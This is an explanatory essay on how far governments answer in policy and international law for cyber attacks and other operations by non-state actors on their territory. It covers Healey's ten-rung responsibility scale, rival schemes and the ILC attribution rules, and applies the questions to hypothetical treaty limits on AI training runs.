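# How far a government answers for attacks and illicit operations by others on its territory

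## Why blame for operations from another country's territory is hard to assign

Criminal gangs, armed groups and companies sometimes operate from one country and do harm in another. The government of the country they operate from may have forbidden the operation, overlooked it, encouraged it or ordered it. The government of the harmed country seldom knows which, at least at first, but it still has to decide whether to ask for help, complain, impose sanctions or retaliate. How far a government answers for such operations is an old question in international law. Cyber attacks have made it more pressing because the attackers can hide easily, and proposals to limit the training of artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty would raise it again.

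A *non-state actor* is a company, criminal group, armed group or individual that is not part of a government. It becomes a *proxy* when its operations serve a state that supports, steers or directs it. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a joint volume by American and Chinese researchers, compares today's state-backed hackers with privateers, the private ships that governments once licensed to raid enemy trade. In a similar bargain, a state may split the loot with the hackers, give them cover or supply them with tools for breaking into networks.

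A state's *territory* is the land, waters and airspace it rules. Its *jurisdiction* is its legal power to make rules, investigate and punish. That power covers some of what its citizens and companies do abroad, but its police can normally work only at home. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), the cybersecurity researcher Herbert Lin points out that the authority to gather evidence does not cross borders as freely as network traffic does. Investigators who trace an attack to a computer in their own country can obtain a search warrant. If the computer is abroad, they have to ask the foreign authorities for help or break into it themselves.

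### Three questions about blame

Someone who asks who is to blame for an operation may want to know any of three things:

- which machines or people carried it out
- which government, if any, had a part in it
- which government can make it stop.

When a state's own forces act, all three questions usually have the same answer. Lin notes that if a warship fires a missile at a foreign vessel in peacetime, the injured state holds the ship's government responsible, and that government has to show that the captain acted alone. Warships carry national markings, and historically only states could build and use such weapons, whereas laptops have no national markings and almost anyone can buy one.

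Lin uses an imagined attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco to show how the answers can differ. The hostile traffic comes from an 84-year-old Arkansas woman's home computer, which a hacker named George has taken over. George is a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group. Two weeks earlier, the group's leader had dinner with a close friend in Russia's security service, who complained about some activity at the San Francisco site but did not mention hacking.

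Investigators can use network records to trace the attack to Arkansas and, with luck, from there to the machine in Greece. Even then they can't be sure that George was using it, because somebody else could have stolen his password. Neither computer holds any trace of the remark at dinner, so they would need a source close to the two men to learn whether it was a grumble or a hint. Lin concludes that one could make a plausible case against Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. States have no broad agreement on how to choose among them, so the choice depends on political judgement as well as facts. Nothing in the story suggests that the Greek government had any part in the attack, but Greek police are the ones who could physically stop George.

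US President Joe Biden separated the same questions in May 2021, after criminals used ransomware against the company that runs the largest US fuel pipeline and the company shut the pipeline down. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Levite and colleagues recount that Biden said US intelligence had no evidence of Russian involvement. But the criminals were in Russia, and he held that the Russians had "some responsibility to deal with this".

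### From victim to commander

Two identical operations can involve a government to very different degrees. Suppose six hackers in one country, Arland, shut down the cranes at a port in another, Besmark.

The role of Arland's government could range from being a victim of the hackers to directing them. The hackers may have broken into its tax office and launched the attack from the computers there, while the police hunt them. The police may know where the hackers work but employ nobody who can investigate a computer crime. Or the police could close the place tomorrow, but a minister tells them to leave alone a gang that robs only foreigners. The minister might also praise the hackers on television as patriots. An intelligence officer might give them the plans of the port's network. In the most extreme case, the officer chooses the port as the target, sets the time and orders the attack.

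In each case, the port's engineers see stopped cranes, the same malicious program on the machines and traffic from an address in Arland. The cases differ in what officials in Arland knew, what they could do and what they told the hackers, none of which Besmark can see directly. Yet Besmark would want to respond differently in each case. It would help a government that is hunting the gang, and perhaps train a police force that lacks investigators. It would put pressure on a *tolerant government*, meaning one that knows of an illicit operation on its territory and could act but does not. If one of Arland's own officers ordered the attack, Besmark would have grounds to treat it as Arland's.

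### Responsibility in policy and in law

The phrase "state responsibility" has two meanings, and writers on cyber attacks do not always say which they intend.

In the policy sense, the responsible government is the one that other governments should press to stop an operation, whether or not it broke the law. In *Beyond Attribution*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Jason Healey (2012) argued for starting with this kind of responsibility. He said that analysts suffer from "attribution fixation", the belief that they cannot assess which organisation or nation was behind an attack until technical evidence identifies the attacking machines. Such evidence rarely lets them do so, he argued, because the Internet favours anonymity. He wanted officials to hold nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or that their citizens conduct. Under this rule,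 a victim knows at once whom to contact, but the rule is blunt. In Lin's story, it makes Greece responsible because of its territory and China because of its citizen, although the only hint of a government motive concerns Russia.

The legal sense is narrower. It concerns a state's liability for a breach of international law that is its own act or omission. The standard text is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which a United Nations body of jurists drew up. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when two conditions hold together:

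- the conduct, whether an action or a failure to act, is attributable to the state under international law
- the conduct breaches an international obligation of that state.

Investigators use "attribution" to mean establishing who carried out an act, while lawyers use it to mean deciding whether the act counts as the state's. Acts by soldiers, police and ministries in their official roles count as the state's even when they exceed their orders. A private group's acts count only in some circumstances, for instance when the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A state can still breach its obligations by failing to restrain a private group, but it is then responsible for its own failure to act, not for the group's attack.

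A state that is legally responsible for a wrongful act must end it and make full reparation for the injury. The injured state may suspend some of its own obligations towards the responsible state to press it to comply, but may not use force for that purpose. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyberspace's Other Attribution Problem*, a victim that cannot satisfy the legal tests for responsibility can only use force that other countries will regard as illegitimate, or fall back on criminal sanctions and diplomatic protest.

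A government can therefore be responsible in one of the two senses but not the other. If Arland's police have no one able to investigate, Arland is still the government Besmark should call, even though it may have broken no rule.

### What a limit on AI training would forbid

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. In a *training run*, computers feed the model examples and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and most demanding stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

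An *AI chip* is a processor suited to these calculations. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, explains that GPUs can do many calculations at the same time. Companies install such chips by the thousand in data centres. A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works.

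An international limit could forbid any AI training run above a set number of FLOP. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². People could keep using existing models.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years at full speed to reach the ceiling. Ten thousand would take about 28 hours. Real runs take longer because chips do not work at full speed throughout. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times what their draft would allow.

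No international limit on AI training is in force, so *illicit AI training*, meaning training that breaches such a limit, is for now a hypothetical offence. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He told the Security Council the next day that effective cooperation means agreeing on common baselines for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the United States, technology executives brought together by President Donald Trump in September signed an agreement. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes it as mainly self-regulation. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025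 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist.

If governments did agree on a limit, inspectors would face the same three questions about blame: which company ran which chips, whether a government had licensed, funded or ordered the work, and which government could switch the machines off. The last question might have several answers. Developers can now divide a run among data centres, as Bengio and colleagues note, and those data centres need not be in one country, or in the country where the developer has its headquarters.

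### Harm already done and danger still to come

By the time Besmark asks who stopped its cranes, the harm has happened, and there is a victim, a repair bill and usually some technical trace. A training run in another country may not have injured anyone. It is what Bengio and colleagues call a hazard, an activity with the potential to cause harm. Its risk depends on how probable and how severe that harm would be, and neither is known. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and they chose a low ceiling on training for that reason. A government that hosts a forbidden run could therefore dispute both the danger and its own part in the run.

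An inquiry into an attack can last a year and still lead to compensation, sanctions or criminal charges, but an inquiry meant to stop an AI model from being created has only the weeks or months that the training run lasts. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply through use. After that, governments would have to control the model's use as well as any further training, which would require much more intrusive measures.

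The victim of a cyber operation is sometimes also trying to prevent future harm. Some intrusions only prepare for a later attack, and a gang that has extorted one port may be planning to extort another.

Under the law on state responsibility, the wording of an obligation determines when a state breaches it. Under Article 14 of the International Law Commission's text, a state that must prevent an event breaches its duty only when the event occurs. If a treaty obliged governments to prevent harm from AI, a government that let a dangerous run go ahead would not breach that duty until the harm occurred. If the treaty obliged them to prevent runs above a certain size, the breach would begin when a run passed that size, even if nobody had been hurt. Under Article 13, a state breaches an obligation only if it is bound by it at the time of the act, so a government that had never joined the treaty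 would not breach it in either case.

### Four views and three disputes

There are four competing views on what should follow from a government's part in an operation. The first is that governments should be graded by how far they took part, mainly on a ten-level scale Healey devised for cyber attacks. The second is that a state answers for the groups it controls. The third is that a state answers for harm it fails to take reasonable steps to prevent. The fourth, which the draft AI agreement follows, is that other states should act against the danger regardless of the government's part in the operation.

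Their supporters disagree about whether it is possible to tell from the evidence if a government merely tolerates an operation or encourages or directs it, and whether pressure on a tolerant government works. They also disagree about whether a government's level of involvement should decide how others respond to illicit AI training.

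## First view: grade a government by how far it took part

Healey's scale has ten levels, or *rungs*. The lowest is for a government that helps to stop an attack, and the highest is for one whose own forces and outside hackers attack together under a single command. He published the scale in a journal article, *The Spectrum of National Responsibility for Cyberattacks* (Healey, 2011), and again in his Atlantic Council brief the following year.

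He meant it for analysts who know only some of the facts and for the officials they advise. The grade describes a government's part in one attack or campaign, so the same government can be on rung 1 for an attack on a foreign bank and on rung 7 for an attack on a foreign ministry a month later.

### The ten rungs

1. *Prohibited.* The government will help to stop the attack, which may start in its territory or merely pass through its networks.
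2. *Prohibited but inadequate.* The government cooperates and would stop the attack, but can't. It may lack the laws, procedures or technical tools, or the "political will" to use them.
3. *Ignored.* The government knows about the attack and, as a matter of policy, takes no official action.
4. *Encouraged.* Outsiders control and carry out the attack. The government encourages them as a matter of policy, for example through editorials in the state press.
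5. *Shaped.* Outsiders still control and carry out the attack, but the government gives them some support, such as informal contact between the group and like-minded officials.
6. *Coordinated.* The government suggests targets, timing or other details to the attackers, usually out of public view, and may give them technical help.
7. *Ordered.* The government directs proxies to carry out the attack on its behalf.
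8. *Rogue-conducted.* Part of the government's own cyber forces carries out the attack without the leadership's knowledge or approval.
9. *Executed.* The government carries out the attack with cyber forces under its direct control.
10. *Integrated.* The government combines its own forces and outside attackers under common command.

In the imagined attack on Besmark's port, Arland's government is on rung 1 while its police hunt the hackers who broke into the tax office. It is on rung 2 if the police have nobody who can investigate. It moves to rung 3 when the minister tells the police to leave the gang alone, and his praise on television moves it to rung 4. An intelligence officer who hands over plans of the port's network takes it to rung 5, or to rung 6 if he also hints at what to do with them. An order to attack puts it on rung 7. For the top three rungs, the officer's own unit would have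 to do the hacking. The government would be on rung 8 if the unit acted without telling the minister, rung 9 if it acted on his instructions, and rung 10 if it worked alongside the gang under one commander.

Healey also simplifies the scale to whether a government ignores, abets or conducts an attack. Rungs 4 to 6 are degrees of abetting, and rungs 8 to 10 are ways of conducting. Rung 7, ordering a proxy to attack, has elements of both. The simpler version fits the bottom of the scale less well, because only the government on rung 3 ignores the attack. Governments on rungs 1 and 2 want it stopped, but Healey still gives them a small share of responsibility because insecure computers in their territory played a part.

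### From Beijing in 1999 to Estonia in 2007

In May 1999, US aircraft taking part in NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and crowds in Beijing threw stones at the US embassy. Healey uses the episode to show how governments assign blame when no computers are involved. US officials did not need to know who had thrown which stone to hold the Chinese government responsible, because the US embassy was in China's capital and Chinese police could clear the street.

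He thinks the 2007 attack on Estonia called for the same approach. According to *Projecting Power*, Mannan's (2020) review of Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries*, the trouble began when Estonia decided to move a Soviet-era statue out of the centre of its capital, against the Russian government's warnings. Attackers then flooded Estonian websites with so much traffic that Estonians lost access to newspapers, bank accounts and government sites. Engineers who traced the traffic machine by machine found hijacked computers in many countries, which did little to show who was to blame, but the quarrel over the statue pointed to the Russian government.

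Healey imagines a telephone call between presidents during an attack of this kind. The caller would hold the other president's country responsible and ask him to make the attack stop, without having to prove who was carrying it out. A president who offers police help puts his government on rung 1, and one who asks for technicians puts it on rung 2. But a flat denial could come from a government on any rung from 3 upwards, so the call would do less to tell those governments apart.

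Healey's argument depends on the two cases being more alike than they are. In Beijing, everyone could see where the crowd was, and the host government had a long-standing treaty duty to protect embassies. In the Estonian case, a caller had to infer from the politics that Moscow could stop the flood. That inference has held up fairly well. Maurer (2018), in *Cyber Mercenaries and the Crisis in Ukraine*, writes that a member of the Russian parliament has openly acknowledged the mobilisation of Nashi, a pro-government youth movement, in support of the attack. But the admission does not show which rung the government was on, which would be rung 3 if officials merely watched Nashi mobilise and rung 6 if they suggested the target.

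Healey wants the response to get stronger the more a government is involved and the more it refuses to cooperate. A government that wants to stop attacks but can't should get help, such as training and technical aid. One that can stop them but won't should face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions. If it still refuses, he does not rule out force. A victim that starts with sanctions against a government on rung 2 punishes a potential partner for lacking the means to stop attacks.

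Healey intends the scale for major attacks, not for every fraudulent email. Each rung describes a government's involvement, which is only part of what a victim needs to know. His follow-up brief, *When 'Not My Problem' Isn't Enough*, works through an extended example in which several nations become more responsible for an attack on another. A nation's responsibility seems to depend on how severe and obvious the attack is, how easily the nation could stop it and how long it lasts. A country whose networks carry a flood of hostile traffic for ten minutes has hardly had time to notice. It bears much more responsibility if the flood lasts three weeks, the victim has complained daily and the network operator could block the traffic in an afternoon.

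That brief treats the duty to take reasonable steps as a matter of political pressure, whether or not a treaty imposes it. It also points to a gap in any scale that grades only governments, since such a scale has no level for a network operator that refuses to block an attack. Companies built and own most of the Internet, and Healey suggests that their neutrality in a conflict may matter more than that of nations.

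### Faults in the order

The first problem is that rungs 2 and 3 overlap. Healey lists a lack of "political will", alongside missing laws and tools, among the reasons why a government on rung 2 fails to stop an attack. But a government that has the laws and tools and lacks the will to use them also fits his description of rung 3. Suppose Arland's police could close the gang's office tomorrow, but the minister holds them back because the gang is popular in a town where he needs votes. He may sincerely want the attacks to stop. His government could be placed on either rung, and the choice matters because Healey recommends aid for rung 2 and pressure for rung 3. The overlap would disappear if rung 2 covered only governments that try to stop attacks and fail.

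Another difficulty with rung 2 is that a government can choose to be incapable. In *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, a study for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, Byman (2005) observes that many governments never strengthen their police, laws or intelligence services against terrorists, either because they don't see a serious problem or because they sympathise with the cause. Such a government is telling the truth when it says it can't act. Whether it deserves sympathy depends on why it is so weak, and finding that out takes longer than checking whether it has investigators.

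There is also no rung for a government that does not know what is happening on its territory. A government on rung 1 will help, one on rung 2 is already cooperating, and one on rung 3 knows and does nothing. An ignorant government presumably belongs on rung 1 if it would help once told, but that requires guessing what it would do. The telephone call is also valuable because it informs a government that may not have known, which then has to act, explain why it can't, or be seen to refuse.

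In the middle of the scale, one piece of evidence can fit three rungs. Healey mentions government hackers who attack foreign targets in their spare time under rungs 4, 5 and 6. Imagine that Besmark catches an Arland intelligence officer breaking into the port's network from home on a Saturday. If his superiors merely approve of patriotic hacking, the government has encouraged the attack (rung 4). If he and like-minded colleagues are helping the gang informally, it has shaped the attack (rung 5). If somebody at the office suggested the port as a target, it has coordinated the attack (rung 6). If nobody above him knew or approved, the case looks more like rung 8, unless he counts as a private citizen when off duty. The analyst needs to know what passed between the officer and his superiors, because knowing where he works and lives isn't enough to choose a rung.

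From rung 3 to rung 7, a government ranks higher the more deliberately its leaders take part in the attack. On rung 8, the leaders may not know about the attack and might stop it if they found out, yet Healey ranks them above leaders who ordered a proxy to attack. This ranking makes sense if the question is whose forces carried out the attack, and it agrees with the legal rule on officials who exceed their orders. But it is a poor guide to the response. A president whose rogue unit is attacking a foreign port may be as keen to stop the attack as a president on rung 1, and better placed to do so, since he can discipline the unit. A caller who assumes that rung 8 means more hostility than rung 7 will threaten a president who might have welcomed the information.

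Ranking rung 10 above rung 9 in responsibility is also hard to defend. A government that attacks with its own forces is already fully responsible for the attack. Adding civilian hackers to the same chain of command may make the attack larger or harder to trace, but it cannot make the government more responsible.

A group's legal form can greatly affect which rung its attacks belong on. Mannan describes Chosun Expo, a joint venture between the two Koreas that the North kept running after the South withdrew. It did ordinary programming work for paying customers. US prosecutors called it a front for the North Korean government and charged one of its programmers over intrusions that included the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. A manager supervised the staff, and a separate political attaché monitored them. With the same government control over the programmers, the theft could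 belong on any of three rungs. It belongs on rung 7 if Chosun Expo was a contractor that took instructions, on rung 9 if the company was an arm of the state under another name, and on rung 10 if its staff worked with official hackers under joint command.

A group can also work for one government from another's territory. In Kyiv in 2015, Maurer met Eugene Dokukin, the self-declared commander of the Ukrainian Cyber Forces, a group of volunteers who attacked websites and leaked documents from Russia's interior ministry. Some of the volunteers lived in Germany and Britain. An operation by a volunteer in Germany needs two grades: one for what Ukrainian officials encouraged or supplied, and one for what German officials knew and did. The government where the volunteer lives may not have the higher grade, so Russia could have had a complaint against Ukraine while needing Germany's help to stop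 the volunteer.

### One scale or several

Five separate facts go into a government's place on the scale:

- whether it knew of the attack
- whether it had the capacity to stop it
- whether it had the will to stop it
- whether it supported the attackers
- whether it commanded them.

A single scale would measure all five properly if they always came in a fixed order, so that a government that commands a group also supports it, and one that supports a group also knows what the group is doing. They often do, but not always. A ministry may fund a club of patriotic hackers and learn about the stopped cranes from the news, so it supports the group without knowing about the attack. An officer may pick the target for a gang that needs neither money nor tools from him, so he commands the gang but hardly supports it.

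A government can even support a group without wanting it to succeed. According to a review in Middle East Quarterly, Byman's six kinds of state supporter of terrorism include "antagonistic supporters", which back a group in order to control it or weaken its cause. The others are strong supporters, which have both commitment and resources; weak supporters, which have little to offer; lukewarm supporters, which favour the cause but do little to advance it; passive supporters; and unwilling hosts. The six kinds differ in motive and means as well as in degree, so no single number would capture them.

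The five facts also call for different responses. A government that did not know what was happening needs information, and training or pressure would do little. If a government gave support, one remedy is to cut off money or tools. Two governments can both be on rung 2, one because it has no investigators and the other because its minister is afraid of his voters. An official who knows only that a government is on rung 2 cannot tell whether to offer it training or give it an ultimatum.

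In *Understanding, and Misunderstanding, State Sponsorship of Terrorism*, Byman (2022) comes to a similar view of another grading scheme, the official US list of state sponsors of terrorism, which a country is either on or off. He calls the list dated, politicised and analytically muddy. He would have the US government assess each criterion of sponsorship separately, including different forms of passive support, which would in effect produce several lists. He thinks change will be difficult because the list's faults are as much deliberate as accidental. Officials can use a vague list to spare a friend or name an enemy. They would face the same temptation with a ten-rung scale, particularly where one phrase, such as "political will", can justify either of two grades.

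A government's rung also doesn't measure how much it contributed to the harm. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda recruited and raised money in Germany with little interference, received money from many Saudis and planned operations in Malaysia. Byman stresses that none of these governments sponsored al-Qaeda and that several were its bitter enemies. But he judges that their inaction mattered at least as much to the attacks as al-Qaeda's haven in Afghanistan. A ranking by involvement would put Afghanistan's government far above Germany's, even though anyone studying where the plot could have been stopped would need to look closely at Germany.

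A single scale still has an advantage: an official in the middle of an attack can grasp ten labelled situations more easily than a profile of five facts, each with its own uncertainty. Most of Healey's ordering is also uncontroversial. Hardly anyone would deny that a government that orders an attack is more to blame than one that ignores it. The faults are between rungs 2 and 3, among rungs 4 to 6 and around rung 8. An analyst can avoid most of the confusion by reporting the rung together with the fact that justifies it ("rung 2, no investigators"). Nothing supports treating rung 6 as twice as bad as rung 3, or answering every step up with an equal step in the response.

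### Schemes with fewer categories

Other writers draw fewer distinctions. In *Cyber Mercenaries*, Maurer sorts relations between states and proxies into three types, which he treats as regions of a continuum. *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations* (Weber 2018) summarises them. In *delegation*, a state hands a task to a proxy and keeps effective control over it. In *orchestration*, a state gives money or practical help to a group that shares its ideology and supports its goals. In *sanctioning*, a state ignores what a proxy does, and its inaction makes the activity possible. Maurer's use of "sanctioning" to mean permitting could cause confusion, because diplomats use the word to mean punishing.

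His main example of delegation is the United States, whose military Cyber Command screens, closely monitors and can punish the private contractors it hires. His example of orchestration is Iran, where the Revolutionary Guard gave resources to hackers who already had their own political motives. His examples of sanctioning come mainly from the former Soviet Union. According to Mannan, he includes the attack on Estonia because the Russian government knowingly overlooked it. But Weber lists Estonia among the occasions when Russia could quickly mobilise hackers for patriotic purposes, which sounds more like orchestration. Hard cases therefore remain even with fewer categories, and although there are fewer borders to argue over, each one matters more.

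Maurer's scheme works well for describing change over time. He traces China's main approach from sanctioning under Jiang Zemin, through orchestration under Hu Jintao, to delegation under Xi Jinping. These judgements describe a country's habits over a decade, so an official assessing a single recent attack can use them only as background. A state that usually delegates may have merely ignored the gang responsible for that attack.

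*Dark Covenant* (2021), a report by the security company Recorded Future, sorts the ties between Russian cybercriminals and the Russian state into three categories. *Direct associations* are precise links between state institutions and criminals, as when the security service recruits a hacker. *Indirect affiliations* are cases where analysts cannot establish a direct link but see clear signs that the government is using criminals or their tools for its own benefit. *Tacit agreement* covers crime that the Kremlin allows and that serves the state's interests, for instance in its targets and timing, but has no link to the state.

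These categories mix what a government did with what analysts can show. If a leaked document proves that an officer had been giving instructions all along, the case moves from indirect to direct, although nothing about the operation has changed. On Healey's scale, the same document would correct a mistaken grade. The categories also describe links between people and institutions more than particular attacks. A hacker employed by the security service may rob a bank for himself, so his job does not show that anyone ordered the robbery. Tacit agreement also depends partly on whether the state benefits, a factor Healey's scale leaves out. Benefit is a useful clue, but governments benefit from many things they neither arranged nor knew about.

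Byman concentrates on the part of the range that Maurer calls sanctioning. He defines *passive support* as knowingly letting a terrorist group raise money, recruit, find sanctuary or otherwise flourish, without directly aiding it. At the high end, the government knows about the group and could crush it but does not. At the low end, it misjudges the threat or deliberately fails to develop the means to counter it. Byman excludes three kinds of government: those that try to stop a group and fail, as Spain did with Basque separatists; those that are unaware of significant support within their borders, as Indonesia was with al-Qaeda before 2001; and those that want to act but are far too weak, as in Somalia.

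Byman treats the lower levels of involvement better than Healey does. He separates ignorance, weakness and unwillingness, and he includes governments that keep themselves weak. In a later excerpt from his work at the Brookings Institution, he contrasts Yemen's wilful inaction with Jordan, where terrorist cells operated despite a fierce government campaign against them, but he concedes that outsiders can find the two hard to tell apart.

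His cases also show that tolerance is not limited to hostile states. Besides Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Greece, he includes the United States, which tolerated fundraising for the Provisional Irish Republican Army. A government can also take different positions towards the same group at once. The Saudi authorities hunted al-Qaeda's members at home while they let people linked to it collect money. On Healey's scale, they would be on rung 1 for violence inside the kingdom and rung 3 for the financing of violence elsewhere.

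The schemes line up with Healey's rungs only roughly:

| Scheme | Category | Nearest rungs |
|---|---|---|
| Maurer | Sanctioning | 3 |
| Maurer | Orchestration | 4 to 6 |
| Maurer | Delegation | 7, and sometimes 10 |
| Recorded Future | Tacit agreement | 3 |
| Recorded Future | Indirect affiliation | 4 to 7, where proof of a direct link is missing |
| Recorded Future | Direct association | 5 to 10, depending on the operation |
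| Byman | Passive support | 3, and the part of 2 where the government chose to stay weak |

All three schemes include a government that knows and looks away. They disagree more about the levels of involvement above that. A study of Russia's war against Ukraine for Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that they disagree because the relationships themselves are hard to classify. The study, *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026), places Russian proxies on a spectrum. At one end are groups that carry out tasks for the intelligence services, with some freedom in how they do so. At the other are companies that sell hosting, anonymity or money-laundering services to attackers. Ransomware gangs and groups of political hackers come in between, some with the state's tacit approval and some acting entirely on their own. The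 study acknowledges that these relationships "often resist easy categorization". Its spectrum also sorts proxies by closeness to the state at one end and by type of business at the other, so a hosting company may be closer to the security services than a gang in the middle is.

### What users have made of the scale

Healey's scale was slow to catch on. In November 2012, nine months after the Atlantic Council brief, TaoSecurity's computer security blog post *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012) praised his chart as a starting point for debates about attribution but noted that nobody seemed to be using its terms.

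*Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), by Sven Herpig of the European think tank Interface, defines "state-backed" operations as those on rungs 4 to 10, from encouraged to integrated. This reduces the ten grades to two, divided between ignoring an attack and encouraging it. A newspaper editorial praising the hackers then counts as state backing, just as a military operation does. A government that knows the gang's address and protects it by doing nothing does not count as backing it. Byman would disagree, since he regards such inaction as a form of support.

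Once a government is involved enough to have to answer for an operation, Herpig pays little attention to the exact rung. He lists seven "red flags" that should bring a firm response, among them physical injury, interference in elections and the planting of malicious software in civilian infrastructure for later use. How others should respond depends largely on which flags the operation raises and how much harm it does, but also on diplomatic and economic circumstances. This approach avoids most of the problems with the order of the upper rungs, because the response does not depend on whether an operation belongs on rung 6 or rung 8.

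One of Herpig's flags conflicts with Healey's order. Herpig treats the lack or loss of control over an operation as a fault in itself, as when governments outsource attacks without enough supervision, or announce their goals and let patriotic hackers pursue them on their own initiative. Healey's scale assigns less responsibility to a government that keeps its distance from the hackers than to one that directs them. Herpig argues that the distance can make matters worse, because outsiders may not show the restraint expected of official operators, and competition among contractors can increase the number of attacks.

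Maurer similarly advises states to control their proxies more tightly. A government that did so would move up Healey's scale, from encouraging hackers to directing them, and would find it harder to deny its part in their attacks. According to Weber, Maurer argues that a government would still have reason to agree, because it would gain control over escalation and its hackers' tools would be less likely to spread.

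## Second view: a state answers for groups it controls

If a government followed Maurer's advice and controlled its hackers more closely, it would be more likely to be legally responsible for their attacks. International law treats a private group's act as a state's own mainly when the state told the group to do it or controlled the operation. A government that pays and arms a group but lets it choose its own operations can usually avoid responsibility for what the group does. Critics call this a loophole, but defenders of the rule think one that required less state control would do more harm.

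### The case for a high threshold

International law does not make a state answer for everything its citizens, residents and companies do. The International Law Commission's commentary to its 2001 articles explains that a state answers for what it does as an organisation, and that private people who act on their own account are not its instruments. A government that had to answer for every crime its citizens commit abroad would also have a reason to watch and restrict them all.

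Blaming states too readily can also lead to war. In 1923, gunmen who were never identified murdered Enrico Tellini, an Italian general, on Greek soil, along with several colleagues who were helping him mark the border between Greece and Albania. Mussolini's government blamed Greece, then bombarded and occupied the island of Corfu. The League of Nations later asked a panel of jurists when a state is responsible for such a crime. They replied that it is responsible only if it has neglected reasonable measures to prevent the crime and to catch and try the criminals. If a state had to answer for any murder on its soil, Italy would have had a good claim against Greece without knowing who the killers were.

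Another argument concerns incentives. If the law treated ignoring a gang as equivalent to ordering its attacks, Arland's minister would be equally liable whether he left the hackers alone or chose their next target. He would therefore have one less reason not to direct them.

### Whose acts count

Five of the Commission's articles matter most here. Article 4 covers the state's organs, from ministries and courts to the police of a small town. A government is still responsible for a body that in fact acts as one of its organs, even if its own law denies that body official status. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, gives the hypothetical example of a team of officials and private security engineers that handles a cyber emergency under the state's full authority. The team could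 count as an organ even if no statute mentions it.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law gives some governmental power. If a railway company has police powers, its arrests are acts of the state but its ticket sales are not. Article 5 could also cover a security firm that a government hires for national cyber defence.

Under Article 7, a state answers for its officials even when they exceed their orders. In the leading case, two Mexican officers tried and failed to extort money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman in Mexico, then took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the men had used their status as officers and the means that came with it. The Spanish government had justified such a rule in 1898 on the practical ground that a victim could seldom prove whether an agent had acted on orders.

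The rule does not cover purely private acts. The case of the Arland intelligence officer who hacks the port from home on a Saturday is therefore simpler in law than on Healey's scale. It depends mainly on whether he acted in an official capacity, for instance by using his agency's tools and access, and much less on what his superiors think of patriotic hacking.

For private groups, Article 8 requires a state's instructions, direction or control. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák argues that these are three separate tests, although lawyers often run them together:

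- *Instructions* are orders or requests for particular conduct, and they need not be detailed.
- *Direction* is a continuing relationship in which the state leads the group without spelling out each step. Mačák's example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, if anyone ever proves which state was behind it.
- *Control* is a hold over the operation itself, including the power to make it fail.

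A state that only gave a group instructions does not normally answer for acts that clearly go beyond them. If the state had effective control of the operation, it answers even when the group ignored a particular instruction. A state does not automatically answer for the acts of a company it owns, because ownership alone is not control. It does answer if it uses its ownership to obtain a particular result.

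Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own after the event, either explicitly or through its actions. Praising the conduct is not enough.

### Four judgments

In 1980 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, considered whether a state had adopted private acts as its own. Militants had seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and taken its staff hostage. The Court found that the militants had begun as private persons. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, had congratulated them by telephone on the evening of the attack, but that did not make the seizure an act of the Iranian state. At that stage, Iran was responsible only for its own failure to protect the embassy. Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue until the United States gave way, and other Iranian authorities complied. The Court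 held that this decision turned the continuing occupation and the detention of the hostages into acts of Iran.

Control was the issue in Nicaragua's case against the United States, which the Court decided in 1986. The United States had funded, trained and armed the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's government and committed atrocities against civilians. Nicaragua argued that everything the contras did was therefore an American act. The Court found no clear evidence that the contras depended on the United States so completely that they were in effect its organ. It then considered whether the United States had *effective control* of the particular operations during which the alleged abuses occurred. Even general control over a heavily dependent force did not prove that, because the contras could have committed the abuses without American direction.

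The United States still lost much of the case. The Court held it responsible for attacks on ports and oil installations by men it had paid and instructed. The Court also held that the United States had breached its obligations towards Nicaragua by arming and training the contras, although it did not hold the United States responsible for what the contras themselves did.

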